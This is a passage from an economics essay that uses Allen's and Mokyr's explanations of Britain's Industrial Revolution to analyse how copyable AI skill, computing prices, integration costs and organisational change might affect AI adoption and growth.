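Acemoglu also finds that technology tends to be strongly labour saving when machines take over tasks people used to do. He thinks this may well describe Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as Allen and Habakkuk claim, but he does not test it. The jenny shows why the question is hard to answer. If spinners used it to make the same amount of yarn in less time, an additional spinner was worth less than before, but if they could sell three times as much yarn, a spinner with a jenny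 might be worth more. Allen assumes fixed output, which makes the jenny look unprofitable in France but also makes it the kind of machine that scarce labour would encourage.

Acemoglu's condition can also apply to each kind of worker separately, which helps to combine the two explanations of the Industrial Revolution. Spinning machines replaced hand spinners, so a shortage of spinners gave people a reason to invent the machines. But the machines made mechanics more valuable, because they needed mechanics to build and repair them, so a shortage of mechanics would have discouraged invention. On this view, Britain was best placed if its spinners were expensive, as Allen argues, and its mechanics were plentiful, as Mokyr argues.

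Some inventions replaced mechanics too. A lathe with a slide rest did work that had depended on a craftsman's hands, so a shortage of craftsmen made it more useful. Boulton and Watt responded to their own shortage by standardising engine sizes, stocking spare parts and dividing the work into narrow tasks, which let them manage with less-skilled men. Habakkuk thought expensive skilled labour had similarly led Americans to develop machine tools, but Kelly and colleagues consider his claim exaggerated.

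## If skilled workers were the constraint, what would copyable AI skill change?

Boulton and Watt reorganised their work around a shortage of mechanics because they could not quickly get more. If every mechanic trained one apprentice over the official seven-year term and nobody retired, the number of mechanics would double in that time.

Copyable AI skill can multiply much faster. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind, gives an example in which 1,000 copies of a system with human-level ability increase tenfold each year. There would be 100 million copies after five years, according to 新智元's Chinese summary of the report, *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026).

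If Mokyr is right that a shortage of mechanics held other countries back, skill that anyone can copy should speed up a takeoff and make it harder for one country to stay ahead. French steelmakers had to lure workers from Britain to learn Sheffield's methods. If that skill had been software, they could have used it as soon as Sheffield did. Both effects depend on how much of a mechanic's skill software can reproduce.

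### What a mechanic knew

A mechanic's skill consisted of written knowledge, judgement and hand skill. He could get the written knowledge from books and drawings. He needed judgement to work out why an engine was losing steam and what to try next, and hand skill to cut and fit the parts. Much of his judgement and hand skill was tacit.

AI models have already learned a huge amount of written knowledge. On Mokyr's account, this alone would change little, because France had better engineering textbooks than Britain and still fell behind. The skill explanation implies a faster takeoff only if AI can also copy judgement or do without skilled manual workers.

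### A scarce skill that became common

Hobbyists who decompile video games recover readable source code from a finished program, much as French workmen learned to build a spinning jenny by examining a smuggled one. The strictest version, matching decompilation, requires the new code to compile into a program identical to the original. This used to take years for a moderately sized game, even with several active contributors.

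Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have made reverse engineering games far easier. On 15 October 2026, the administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked decompilation projects, announced that the site was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Later that month, Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reported that the site had disabled its public index but would keep its records of existing projects. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other groups have given up altogether.

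Few cases would favour the skill explanation more than this one. A hobbyist already had a computer and a copy of the game, didn't need paying customers, and could check the finished code automatically against the original. Skilled work was almost the only thing in short supply, so output rose quickly once software could do it.

Even here, other shortages soon appeared. The administrator, who uses the name Encounter, wrote that AI speeds up the work when it has "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". But people with an AI subscription were releasing barely functional versions of games that volunteers were still working on, and Encounter could no longer keep track of who was leading which project. These are one administrator's impressions, not a count of finished games, so we can't use them to measure how much faster good work now gets done.

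The closure may also affect training, because volunteers on a shared project could learn from each other, much as eighteenth-century mechanics mostly learned from other mechanics. If AI does most of the work, fewer people may develop the judgement needed to check it.

### Passing on what experts know

Customer support offers better evidence that software can pick up tacit judgement. In *Generative AI at Work* (working paper 2023, journal article 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant, which followed their typed conversations with customers and suggested replies. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it.

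The 2023 version covered 5,179 agents. With the assistant, they solved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents solved 34 per cent more, while the most skilled gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software businesses, notes that the less-skilled agents also began to communicate more like the highly skilled. The assistant seems to have learned the habits of good agents from past conversations and made them available to novices.

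An apprentice learned similarly from a millwright, by watching him deal with one problem after another. Typed conversations record nearly everything a support agent does for a customer, but a furnaceman's work left no such record. Software can therefore learn tacit judgement most easily in jobs where people work on computers. For other jobs, somebody first has to record the work with cameras or other sensors.

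The weak results for the best workers also matter, because Mokyr's argument is about a small, highly skilled minority. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' workflows. A tool that brings novices closer to the average would have helped Boulton and Watt staff their workshops, but supplying another John Wilkinson would have required AI that could match experts at their own work.

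### Can AI match an expert's judgement?

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the same rate continued, time horizons would take about another 22 months to reach 2,000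 hours, roughly a year's full-time work.

A success rate of one in two would be poor for anyone repairing a mine pump. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that models perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Many of a mechanic's jobs were easy to check, since an engine either held steam or leaked, but it was much harder to judge whether he had chosen the right improvement to attempt.

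Researchers call this ability research taste, and two recent tests of it give very different results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements and then chose the better proposal in each pair. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with their choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another expert. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent.

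Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, instead measured how much computing a researcher needed to get results. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt at each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used its computing 2.3 times as efficiently. The efficiency of AI models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

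*TASTE* tests whether a model can predict which of two proposals experts will prefer before anyone has tried either, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. In *TasteVal*, a model can run an experiment, look at the result and try something else, which is closer to how Watt and Crompton worked. *TasteVal* is therefore the better guide to whether AI can copy a mechanic's judgement, and its result suggests that AI can already do so in at least some kinds of research. But those experiments ran on computers, whereas Watt often had to wait for somebody to cast a new cylinder before he could test an idea.

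### Who would do the work by hand?

AI could direct human workers or control robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct people first, because this needs no advance in robotics. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would watch them and give advice as they worked. It could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run and to coordinate many people on a complicated project.

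They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best would about double output, running firms as well as the best ones would triple it, and people leaving office jobs for manual work would double it again. These gains multiply to twelve, which they round down to ten because the inputs are so rough.

The first factor is ambitious because AI direction would have to make nearly every worker as good as those three standard deviations above the mean. The cited studies imply that such workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. If performance is normally distributed, only about one worker in 740 is that good.

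The support agents, who also received advice from AI as they worked, gained 14 per cent on average. Today's models are much better than the one those agents used, so the gain could now be larger. But an agent could send a suggested reply almost unchanged, while a worker who is told to "file a little more off the left side" still has to do the filing.

AI direction would therefore supply judgement more easily than hand skill. An AI system with a camera might have detected when a trainee puddler's iron was ready, which could have shortened his training, but he would still have had to learn how to stir it. Such advice would be more useful to someone operating a machine tool, because the tool provides much of the accuracy.

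Robots could replace the hands altogether, but manufacturers can't copy robots the way developers copy software. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas producing millions of robots would take years even from a perfect design. When they wrote in May 2025, factories had about four million robots, and the latest doubling had taken six years. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent in a year, when the bank had expected 15 to 20 per cent. That is fast for a physical product but slower than the improvement they report for AI software, whose efficiency doubles in a year or less.

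### Why unlimited skill might only double output

Even perfect copies of a mechanic's judgement would need metal, machines and hands to work with. Economists can describe this limit with a formula for output:

Y = [a × S^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, S is the amount of skilled work, and K is all other inputs. For a machine maker, K includes iron, tools, fuel and any hand skill that software can't supply. The weight a measures the importance of skill. The lower ρ is, the harder it is for skilled work to replace the other inputs.

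Suppose that a is 0.5 and ρ is −1. The formula then simplifies to

1/Y = 0.5/S + 0.5/K

This is the time needed for a job with two consecutive stages. When S and K both equal 1, the job takes a day, half for each stage. Doubling the skilled work shortens its stage to a quarter of a day, so the job takes three-quarters of a day and output rises by a third. With unlimited skilled work, that stage takes no time, but the other still takes half a day, so output can at most double, however many copies of the software are running.

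The result is very different if skill was scarce to begin with. In the table, K stays at 1 and the starting amount of skilled work varies.

| Starting amount of skill (S) | Gain in output from doubling skill | Gain in output from doubling everything else | Output with unlimited skill, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 5% | 11 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | 83% | 1.1 |

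The top row shows an economy in which skill is the binding constraint, as Mokyr thinks it was outside Britain. Unlimited skill would raise output elevenfold, while doubling everything else would hardly raise it. The decompilation hobbyists were probably in this position before 2026. In the bottom row, skill is already plentiful, and unlimited copies of it add only 10 per cent to output. So even if mechanics were the constraint in the eighteenth century, we can't infer that skilled work is the constraint on growth now.

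The choice of ρ matters as much as the starting point. With S and K both starting at 1, the effect of more skill is:

| ρ | Output with 10 times the skill | Output with 100 times the skill | Output with unlimited skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

A ρ of −4 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, the value Allen assumes for labour and capital in Britain. If skilled work and the other inputs were that hard to substitute for each other, unlimited skill would raise output by less than a fifth. At a ρ of −0.25, it would multiply output by 16. The disagreement depends on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI skill across a whole economy, so the formula doesn't settle it.

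It also suggests that Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain is too high unless the supply of tools and materials grows as well. If S now stands for manual work, their better and extra workers multiply it by four, but with a ρ of −1 and no more tools, output rises by only 60 per cent. If better-run firms could then get three times as much from the same labour and equipment, output would rise to about 4.8 times its original level, still a very large gain.

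### AI research at Google DeepMind

AI laboratories are a good place to look for this bottleneck, since AI now does a lot of their skilled work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and the process from end to end had not accelerated significantly.

AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people, according to the report's figures in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited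 this to more computing and organisational investment.

A bottleneck would explain these findings well. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of a research project's time, and the rest goes on deciding what to test, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 80 per cent as long, so the laboratory could complete 25 per cent more projects. The actual gain would be smaller, because people still have to guide most of the changes.

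But the steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed little. Improvements may get harder to find as a technology matures, so progress might have slowed without AI's help. A company can also produce much more code without learning much more from its experiments, so the amount of code may be a poor measure of how much skilled work AI has added.

On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to say the process runs on its own.

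His statement and the October report can both be true. AI may have helped the researchers a lot without raising the overall rate of progress enough to show up in the index. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offered different balances of speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence of how fast the underlying technology was improving. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, because Google's parent company plans to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The October report is better evidence because it was an attempt to measure acceleration, though it can't show whether progress sped up in the weeks after it came out.

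In August, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, compared AI's help in designing other models to the use of steam engines to build the next steam engines, though he admitted that AI was still far from being able to redesign itself (鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*). The British precedent is less encouraging than he may have intended. Steam engines helped make iron for more steam engines by blowing air into the furnaces, but on Crafts's estimates steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830.

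### How the bottleneck could give way

Using other inputs more efficiently can ease a shortage of them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, argues that good research taste multiplies the value of computing, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same machines. If the efficiency gain in *TasteVal* held for research in general, it would be like having 2.3 times as much K. In the formula with a ρ of −1, that alone would raise output by 39 per cent. Unlimited skilled work alone would double output, and the two together would multiply it by 4.6. Eight tasks are too few to support that generalization, but they show how AI's judgement could ease a limit that faster coding does not.

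People can also find substitutes for the scarce input. An engineer with an accurate computer simulation can build fewer prototypes, just as Wilkinson's boring machine replaced some hand skill. Changes like these amount to raising ρ. At Google DeepMind, the equivalent would be AI that needed less human guidance, and a fall in the 88 per cent figure would be an early sign.

The supply of other inputs could also grow faster. Once skilled work is unlimited, output in the formula grows exactly as fast as K. Davidson and Hadshar think robots could eventually increase K by making more robots. They tentatively estimate that, with 2025 technology and plenty of AI skill, the number of robots might double in about a year. They also expect that after one to five doublings, robots would be twice as easy to make, which would halve the doubling time.

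With three doublings at each stage, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would grow about 500-fold in just over five years. This calculation ignores shortages of materials, and the learning rates come from other industries because Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data for robots. The process can't begin until robots can do all the work of making more robots, including mining and repairs. Until then, the number of robots depends partly on how many people are available to build them.

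## If relative prices were the constraint, what would copyable AI skill change?

On Allen's figures, more mechanics would not have increased sales of spinning jennies in France unless they had greatly lowered the machine's price. If relative prices held other countries back, a sudden supply of skill should change little, and copyable AI skill would speed up a takeoff much less than Mokyr's explanation suggests.

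AI changes prices as well as the supply of skill, so this reading is too simple. AI lowers what employers pay for skilled work, which gives them less reason to economise on it. It is also a labour-saving machine itself, and employers who use it pay for chips and electricity. It also makes other machines cheaper to develop.

### Less reason to save skilled work

If Boulton and Watt could have copied their best mechanic for a few pence a day, they would have had little reason to standardise their engines, and toolmakers would have had less reason to develop better lathes.

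A modern employer could face a similar choice. Suppose an insurer can pay $15,000 a year for a specialised program that sorts claims and saves $20,000 in clerks' wages. If a general AI model can sort the same claims for $4,000 a year, buying the program would save only that $4,000, so it is no longer worth the price. The insurer is better off, but anyone thinking of developing the program has one fewer potential customer.

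Inventors would turn to work that stayed expensive. If AI makes design and paperwork cheap but can't lay bricks, a bricklaying machine becomes a more attractive project than another office program. How attractive depends on bricklayers' wages, which might rise if AI helps builders waste less time, or fall if office workers who lose their jobs take up building.

### AI as a machine that employers buy

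*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) sets out a standard model of when employers replace workers with machines. In it, only countries with high productivity adopt inventions that reduce the labour needed for a job but increase the capital. Wages elsewhere are too low to justify the extra capital. Adoption then widens the gap between countries. Zeira's later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth*, traces the idea of replacing workers with machines back to Habakkuk and the economist David Champernowne.

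To see how the gap widens, suppose ten workers in a rich country each produce and earn $40,000 a year, and ten in a poor country each produce and earn $10,000. A new machine costs $20,000 a year and can replace one worker, but only in five of the ten jobs. The poor country's employers don't buy it, because a worker costs half as much. The rich country's employers buy five for $100,000, and the five workers they replace produce another $200,000 elsewhere. After subtracting the cost of the machines, output per worker rises from $40,000 to $50,000, so the rich country is now five times as productive as the poor one instead of four.

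The example assumes that the five workers find other jobs that are just as productive. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study what happens when that isn't guaranteed. In their models, employers give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which lowers wages. But it also cuts costs, so people can buy more and employers need more labour for the remaining tasks. New kinds of work may also appear.

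Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. If the machine in the example cost $39,000 a year, employers would still buy it, and five people would still have to find new jobs. But output would rise by just over 1 per cent instead of 25 per cent, so there would be little extra spending to create those jobs.

### Would an AI programmer pay?

Allen's test for the jenny compared the wages it saved with its price and maintenance. An employer considering AI has a few more costs to count:

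wages saved > computing + energy + checking + integration

Checking is the time people spend finding out whether the work is right. Integration is the cost of connecting the AI to a company's records and adapting the company's routines to it. Most companies rent AI over the internet and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The price covers both computing and energy.

According to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written in November 2026. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model can write a change to a real program that is good enough to accept, it cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. Its best score, at the next setting up, was 49.1 per cent.

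Suppose a programmer would need four hours for a job like this, and that 40 per cent of the AI's attempts are good enough to use. Checking an attempt takes the programmer half an hour, and if it fails, she does the job herself. Integration adds $20 per job. The AI is worth using if

p × H × w > c + h × w + i

Here p is the share of usable attempts, H the hours a person would need, w the cost of an hour of their time, c the price of the attempt, h the hours of checking and i the cost of integration. With these values, each attempt saves an average of 1.6 hours and takes 0.5 hours to check, a net saving of 1.1 hours. The employer pays $26.72 for that saving, so AI is worth using wherever an hour of a programmer's time costs more than $24.29.

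At a wage of $100 an hour, the employer gains about $83 by using the software on a job that would otherwise cost $400, but at $10 an hour he loses about $16. The same software therefore pays in a high-wage country and not in a low-wage one, as Allen said of the spinning jenny.

The threshold depends on the model and effort setting the employer chooses. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost more per task than Fable for nearly the same score, even though Opus is cheaper per token. The table assumes a 40 per cent success rate for every setting.

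| Model and effort setting | Price of an attempt | Hourly cost at which it pays, without integration | Hourly cost at which it pays, with $20 for integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, High | $6.72 | $6.11 | $24.29 |
| Opus 5.5, Max | $12.82 | $11.65 | $29.84 |
| Fable 5.2, Max | $44.70 | $40.64 | $58.82 |

The $20 for integration is a guess, and the threshold depends on who does the work. If the company buys the help from abroad at a fixed price, the threshold is $24.29. If its own staff do the work, integration costs less where wages are lower. If that work takes 12 minutes of a programmer's time per job, the threshold falls to $7.47, and the employer who pays $10 an hour should use the AI after all.

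Skill has a large effect on this calculation too. If 80 per cent of attempts were usable instead of 40 per cent, the threshold wage with $20 for integration would fall from $24.29 to $9.90. Free computing would lower it only to $18.18. For jobs that take a person an hour and a quarter or less, checking at a 40 per cent success rate takes at least as much time as the AI saves, so the AI isn't worth using at any wage, even if computing is free. A more skilled model could make it worth using for some of these jobs.

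### Falling prices and rising bills

Economists have to hold AI's ability constant to measure how quickly it becomes cheaper. METR (2026) defines the relevant cost as the lowest cost at which a model can reach a fixed score, which exists only if the model can reach that score.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of getting a given score from an AI model on science, mathematics and programming tests changed over time. Among models that offered the best value, this cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Better chips accounted for a factor of about 1.3 a year and better algorithms for a factor of about three. Stronger competition between sellers explained much of the rest.

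The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the estimate of 3.22 times a year for algorithms on that test, with a 90 per cent range from 1.54 to 6.75, and warns that it comes from a few open models over a short period.

List prices have fallen more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page priced Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens in June 2026, and the November prices were 20 per cent lower. At that pace, prices would fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year. But the newer model is better, so the price of a given result has probably fallen faster than the list price.

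If computing were the only cost, a five- to tenfold annual fall in its price would make the differences between countries short-lived. A country with wages a tenth of those in a high-wage country would find the same AI worth using 12 to 17 months later. In Allen's account, British steam engines took more than a century to become efficient enough for countries with expensive coal. The cost of integration slows AI's spread considerably. In the programming example, a tenfold fall in the price of computing lowers the threshold only from $24.29 to $18.79.

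Even so, many companies' AI bills are rising. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, says the cost of his team's computing is "far beyond the costs of the employees". According to Fortune (2026), Uber spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, or $18,000 a year.

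These bills don't show that AI fails the adoption test. When something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. A team can also sensibly spend more on computing than on pay if the computing produces enough. Catanzaro's team is a poor guide to other employers because it works at Nvidia, which makes the chips.

People also pay for the newest models rather than the cheapest adequate ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do usually ignore what it will cost. If cost grew faster than task length, the best agents would become less competitive with people even as they became more capable. There is little sign of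 this so far on METR's tasks. The length of task that models can complete has grown almost as fast when researchers count only attempts that cost a small fraction of a person's pay as when they count every attempt.

### Chips, electricity and the lack of coalfields

The companies that run the models pay much more for data-centre capital than for electricity. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $50,000, lose a quarter of their value each year, and tie up money that could earn 8 per cent. The user cost of capital is then $16,500 a year. If the chip uses 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $1,050.

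These round numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that energy matters much less for AI than it did for Newcomen's engine. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 6 per cent, while raising the interest rate from 8 to 12 per cent would add 11 per cent. Cheap capital would therefore help a data centre more than cheap power, provided it could get enough power at all. At the same user cost, the $205 billion of infrastructure spending that Google's parent company plans this year would lead to ownership costs of about $68 billion a year before electricity. The true figure is probably lower, because buildings last longer than chips.

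Cheap energy also gives a country less of an advantage over its neighbours than it did in 1750. Coal was expensive to ship, but software can run near a cheap power station and serve customers on another continent. Anthropic charges customers only 10 per cent more if they need Fable 5 to run in the United States. A spinning jenny cost much more in France than in England, but a French company can rent an AI model at much the same price as an English one. The case for adopting AI should therefore differ between countries mainly because of wages and the costs of integrating AI and checking its work.

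### Do high-wage countries use more AI?

AI use is generally higher in richer countries. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3 per cent in the previous period. Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows* reports that the share was 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap had widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its income per head.

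This is what Allen's and Zeira's theories predict, but some countries fit less well. The United States has very high wages and most of the leading AI companies, yet it ranked only 21st, at 31.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 per cent, and both it and Singapore used far more AI than expected for their incomes. Income per head is an imperfect guide to wages, especially in the Emirates, which employ many low-paid migrant workers.

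Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* instead attributes the leading countries' adoption to investing early in digital infrastructure, teaching people to use AI and bringing it into government. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in governments doing these things, but its explanation accounts for the Emirates better than wages do. Use also grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because models had become better at Asian languages.

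The bigger problem with using these figures to test the price explanation is what they measure. Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product for any purpose. Stanford HAI notes that most such tools are free or nearly free, so a low wage is no reason to avoid them. Wages should matter most for expensive agents that take over whole jobs, but in 2025 the share of companies using agents was still below 10% in nearly every business function. The country rankings mostly reflect how many people have the internet access, education and kind of job that make a chatbot useful. Figures on what companies in each country pay for agents would be a much better test.

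### Cheaper machines, but only where they pay

Lower development costs help when a machine has customers but too few to repay its inventor. If AI cut the cost of developing a program to a tenth, a tenth as many users would repay it, so many specialised programs could become worth writing. Users still wouldn't buy a program that costs each of them more to run than it saves.

Google claimed that its AI agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #170*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan investigated and found the claim was mostly publicity, with some truth to it. Even a fair figure would leave out the cost of maintaining the program and persuading people to use it.

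Svanberg, Li and colleagues showed in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) how large those remaining costs could be. They examined 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as checking goods for damage or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurately it had to be done, estimated the cost of building a computer-vision system that accurate, and compared this with the wages the system would save over five years.

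Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera that could recognise spoiled food would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. The researchers estimate that the system would cost $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the total over five years is about $2.9 million before the cost of data and computing, while the savings are worth about $64,000. About 45 bakeries would have to share the system for the savings to cover that cost.

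Even then, most of the money went to engineers, and computing was a small part of the cost. At an assumed 34 cents an hour for a suitable chip, running a system for as many hours as a full-time employee works cost about $800 a year.

They concluded that only 23 per cent of the wages paid for these tasks would have been worth replacing with AI. They also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data and computing and only $165,000 of development work. This cut the cost of building the system by more than nine-tenths, but the share rose only to 49 per cent. The bakery still wouldn't buy the system, because maintenance alone would cost $122,840 a year, nearly nine times what the system would save.

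This rise is slow because most firms are small and divide their work into many tasks. A few large employers could justify a system costing over $100 million, while some tasks were not worth automating even at $1,000. So each tenfold fall in cost makes only some more of the work worth automating. This is the best evidence against expecting cheap AI development to mechanise everything at once.

Sharing a system across firms made far more automation worthwhile than cheaper development did. If one system could do each task for the whole American economy, 88 per cent of the wages would have been worth replacing. But Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sellers could get so many firms onto one system, and expected automation to spread mostly through falling costs. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by members of the same team, predicted an early burst of automation, then a slower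 phase while employers waited for new business models or much lower costs.

The 2024 study considered only whether AI could replace a person on a task completely. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, lets firms use AI for part of a task and keep people for the rest. This is often the cheapest choice, because the last improvements in accuracy are the most expensive. In the paper's estimates for a task with 500 possible answers, using four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times as large raised the share of human work replaced from 35 to 75 per cent. With only two possible answers, the same increase raised the share from 80 to 91 per cent.

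| Who shares the system | Wages worth automating in full | Wages worth automating in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Firms in the same narrow industry group | — | 96.7% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 99.6% |

The percentages refer to wages for tasks that computer vision could do, which make up less than 4 per cent of all American pay. The firm-level figure is lower than the 23 per cent in the 2024 study, but the two studies model costs differently, so the gap doesn't mean that AI has become less attractive. Both find that sharing makes the largest difference.

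Sharing AI systems has become much more common since 2024. A company that rents Fable 5.2 doesn't pay to develop its own system, and the same model can serve a bakery, a law firm and a hospital. Svanberg and colleagues had noted that language models transfer between uses better than vision models do. They had also worried that firms would be slow to sign up for new services, but by 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in some form. The cost of developing a separate system therefore now prevents far fewer uses. Each company still has to pay to integrate the model and check its work, and these costs don't fall just because other companies have paid them too.

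### When companies don't know what to do with it

Some employers have access to AI that should pay for itself but still gain little from it. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers, but most haven't worked out what to do next.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this kind of problem will determine how quickly AI changes society. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. Neither Allen nor Mokyr treats the speed of such change as the binding constraint.

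Kapoor and colleagues' main example is new medicines. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Neither cheaper computing nor more skilled chemists would shorten the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could change their procedures.

Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The essay argues that organisations adopt AI decades after its invention where mistakes like this can kill people, and that they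 have good reason to be slow.

Part of this fits the adoption test. Retraining staff is an integration cost, and a hospital that has to watch for missed cases of sepsis pays more for checking. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, where checking costs the most. But a drug company can't shorten a legally required trial by spending more on integration, because that decision belongs to a regulator, who doesn't receive the savings.

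The history of cotton suggests that new businesses can spread a technology even when existing organisations are slow to change. Arkwright and others built spinning mills and took customers from the merchants who ran networks of home spinners, so machine spinning could spread before all those merchants reorganised. New companies that organise their work around AI could do the same today, at least in industries where anyone may enter and customers can easily switch. This would be much harder in medicine or government.

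Evidence from inside individual companies is the clearest sign that something besides prices and skill is at work. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, writes that in almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive than a year earlier. The rest of the company struggles to keep up, which leads to political infighting rather than company-wide gains. He partly blames the tools, which help one person at a time rather than a whole organisation.

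Mollick's figures come from conversations with executives, and nobody seems to have measured them carefully. But teams in the same company can usually rent the same models at the same prices, and differences in pay between them are far less than tenfold. Some teams may have work that is easier for AI to do and for people to check. Comparing teams that do the same job would show how much of the difference comes from how they organise it.
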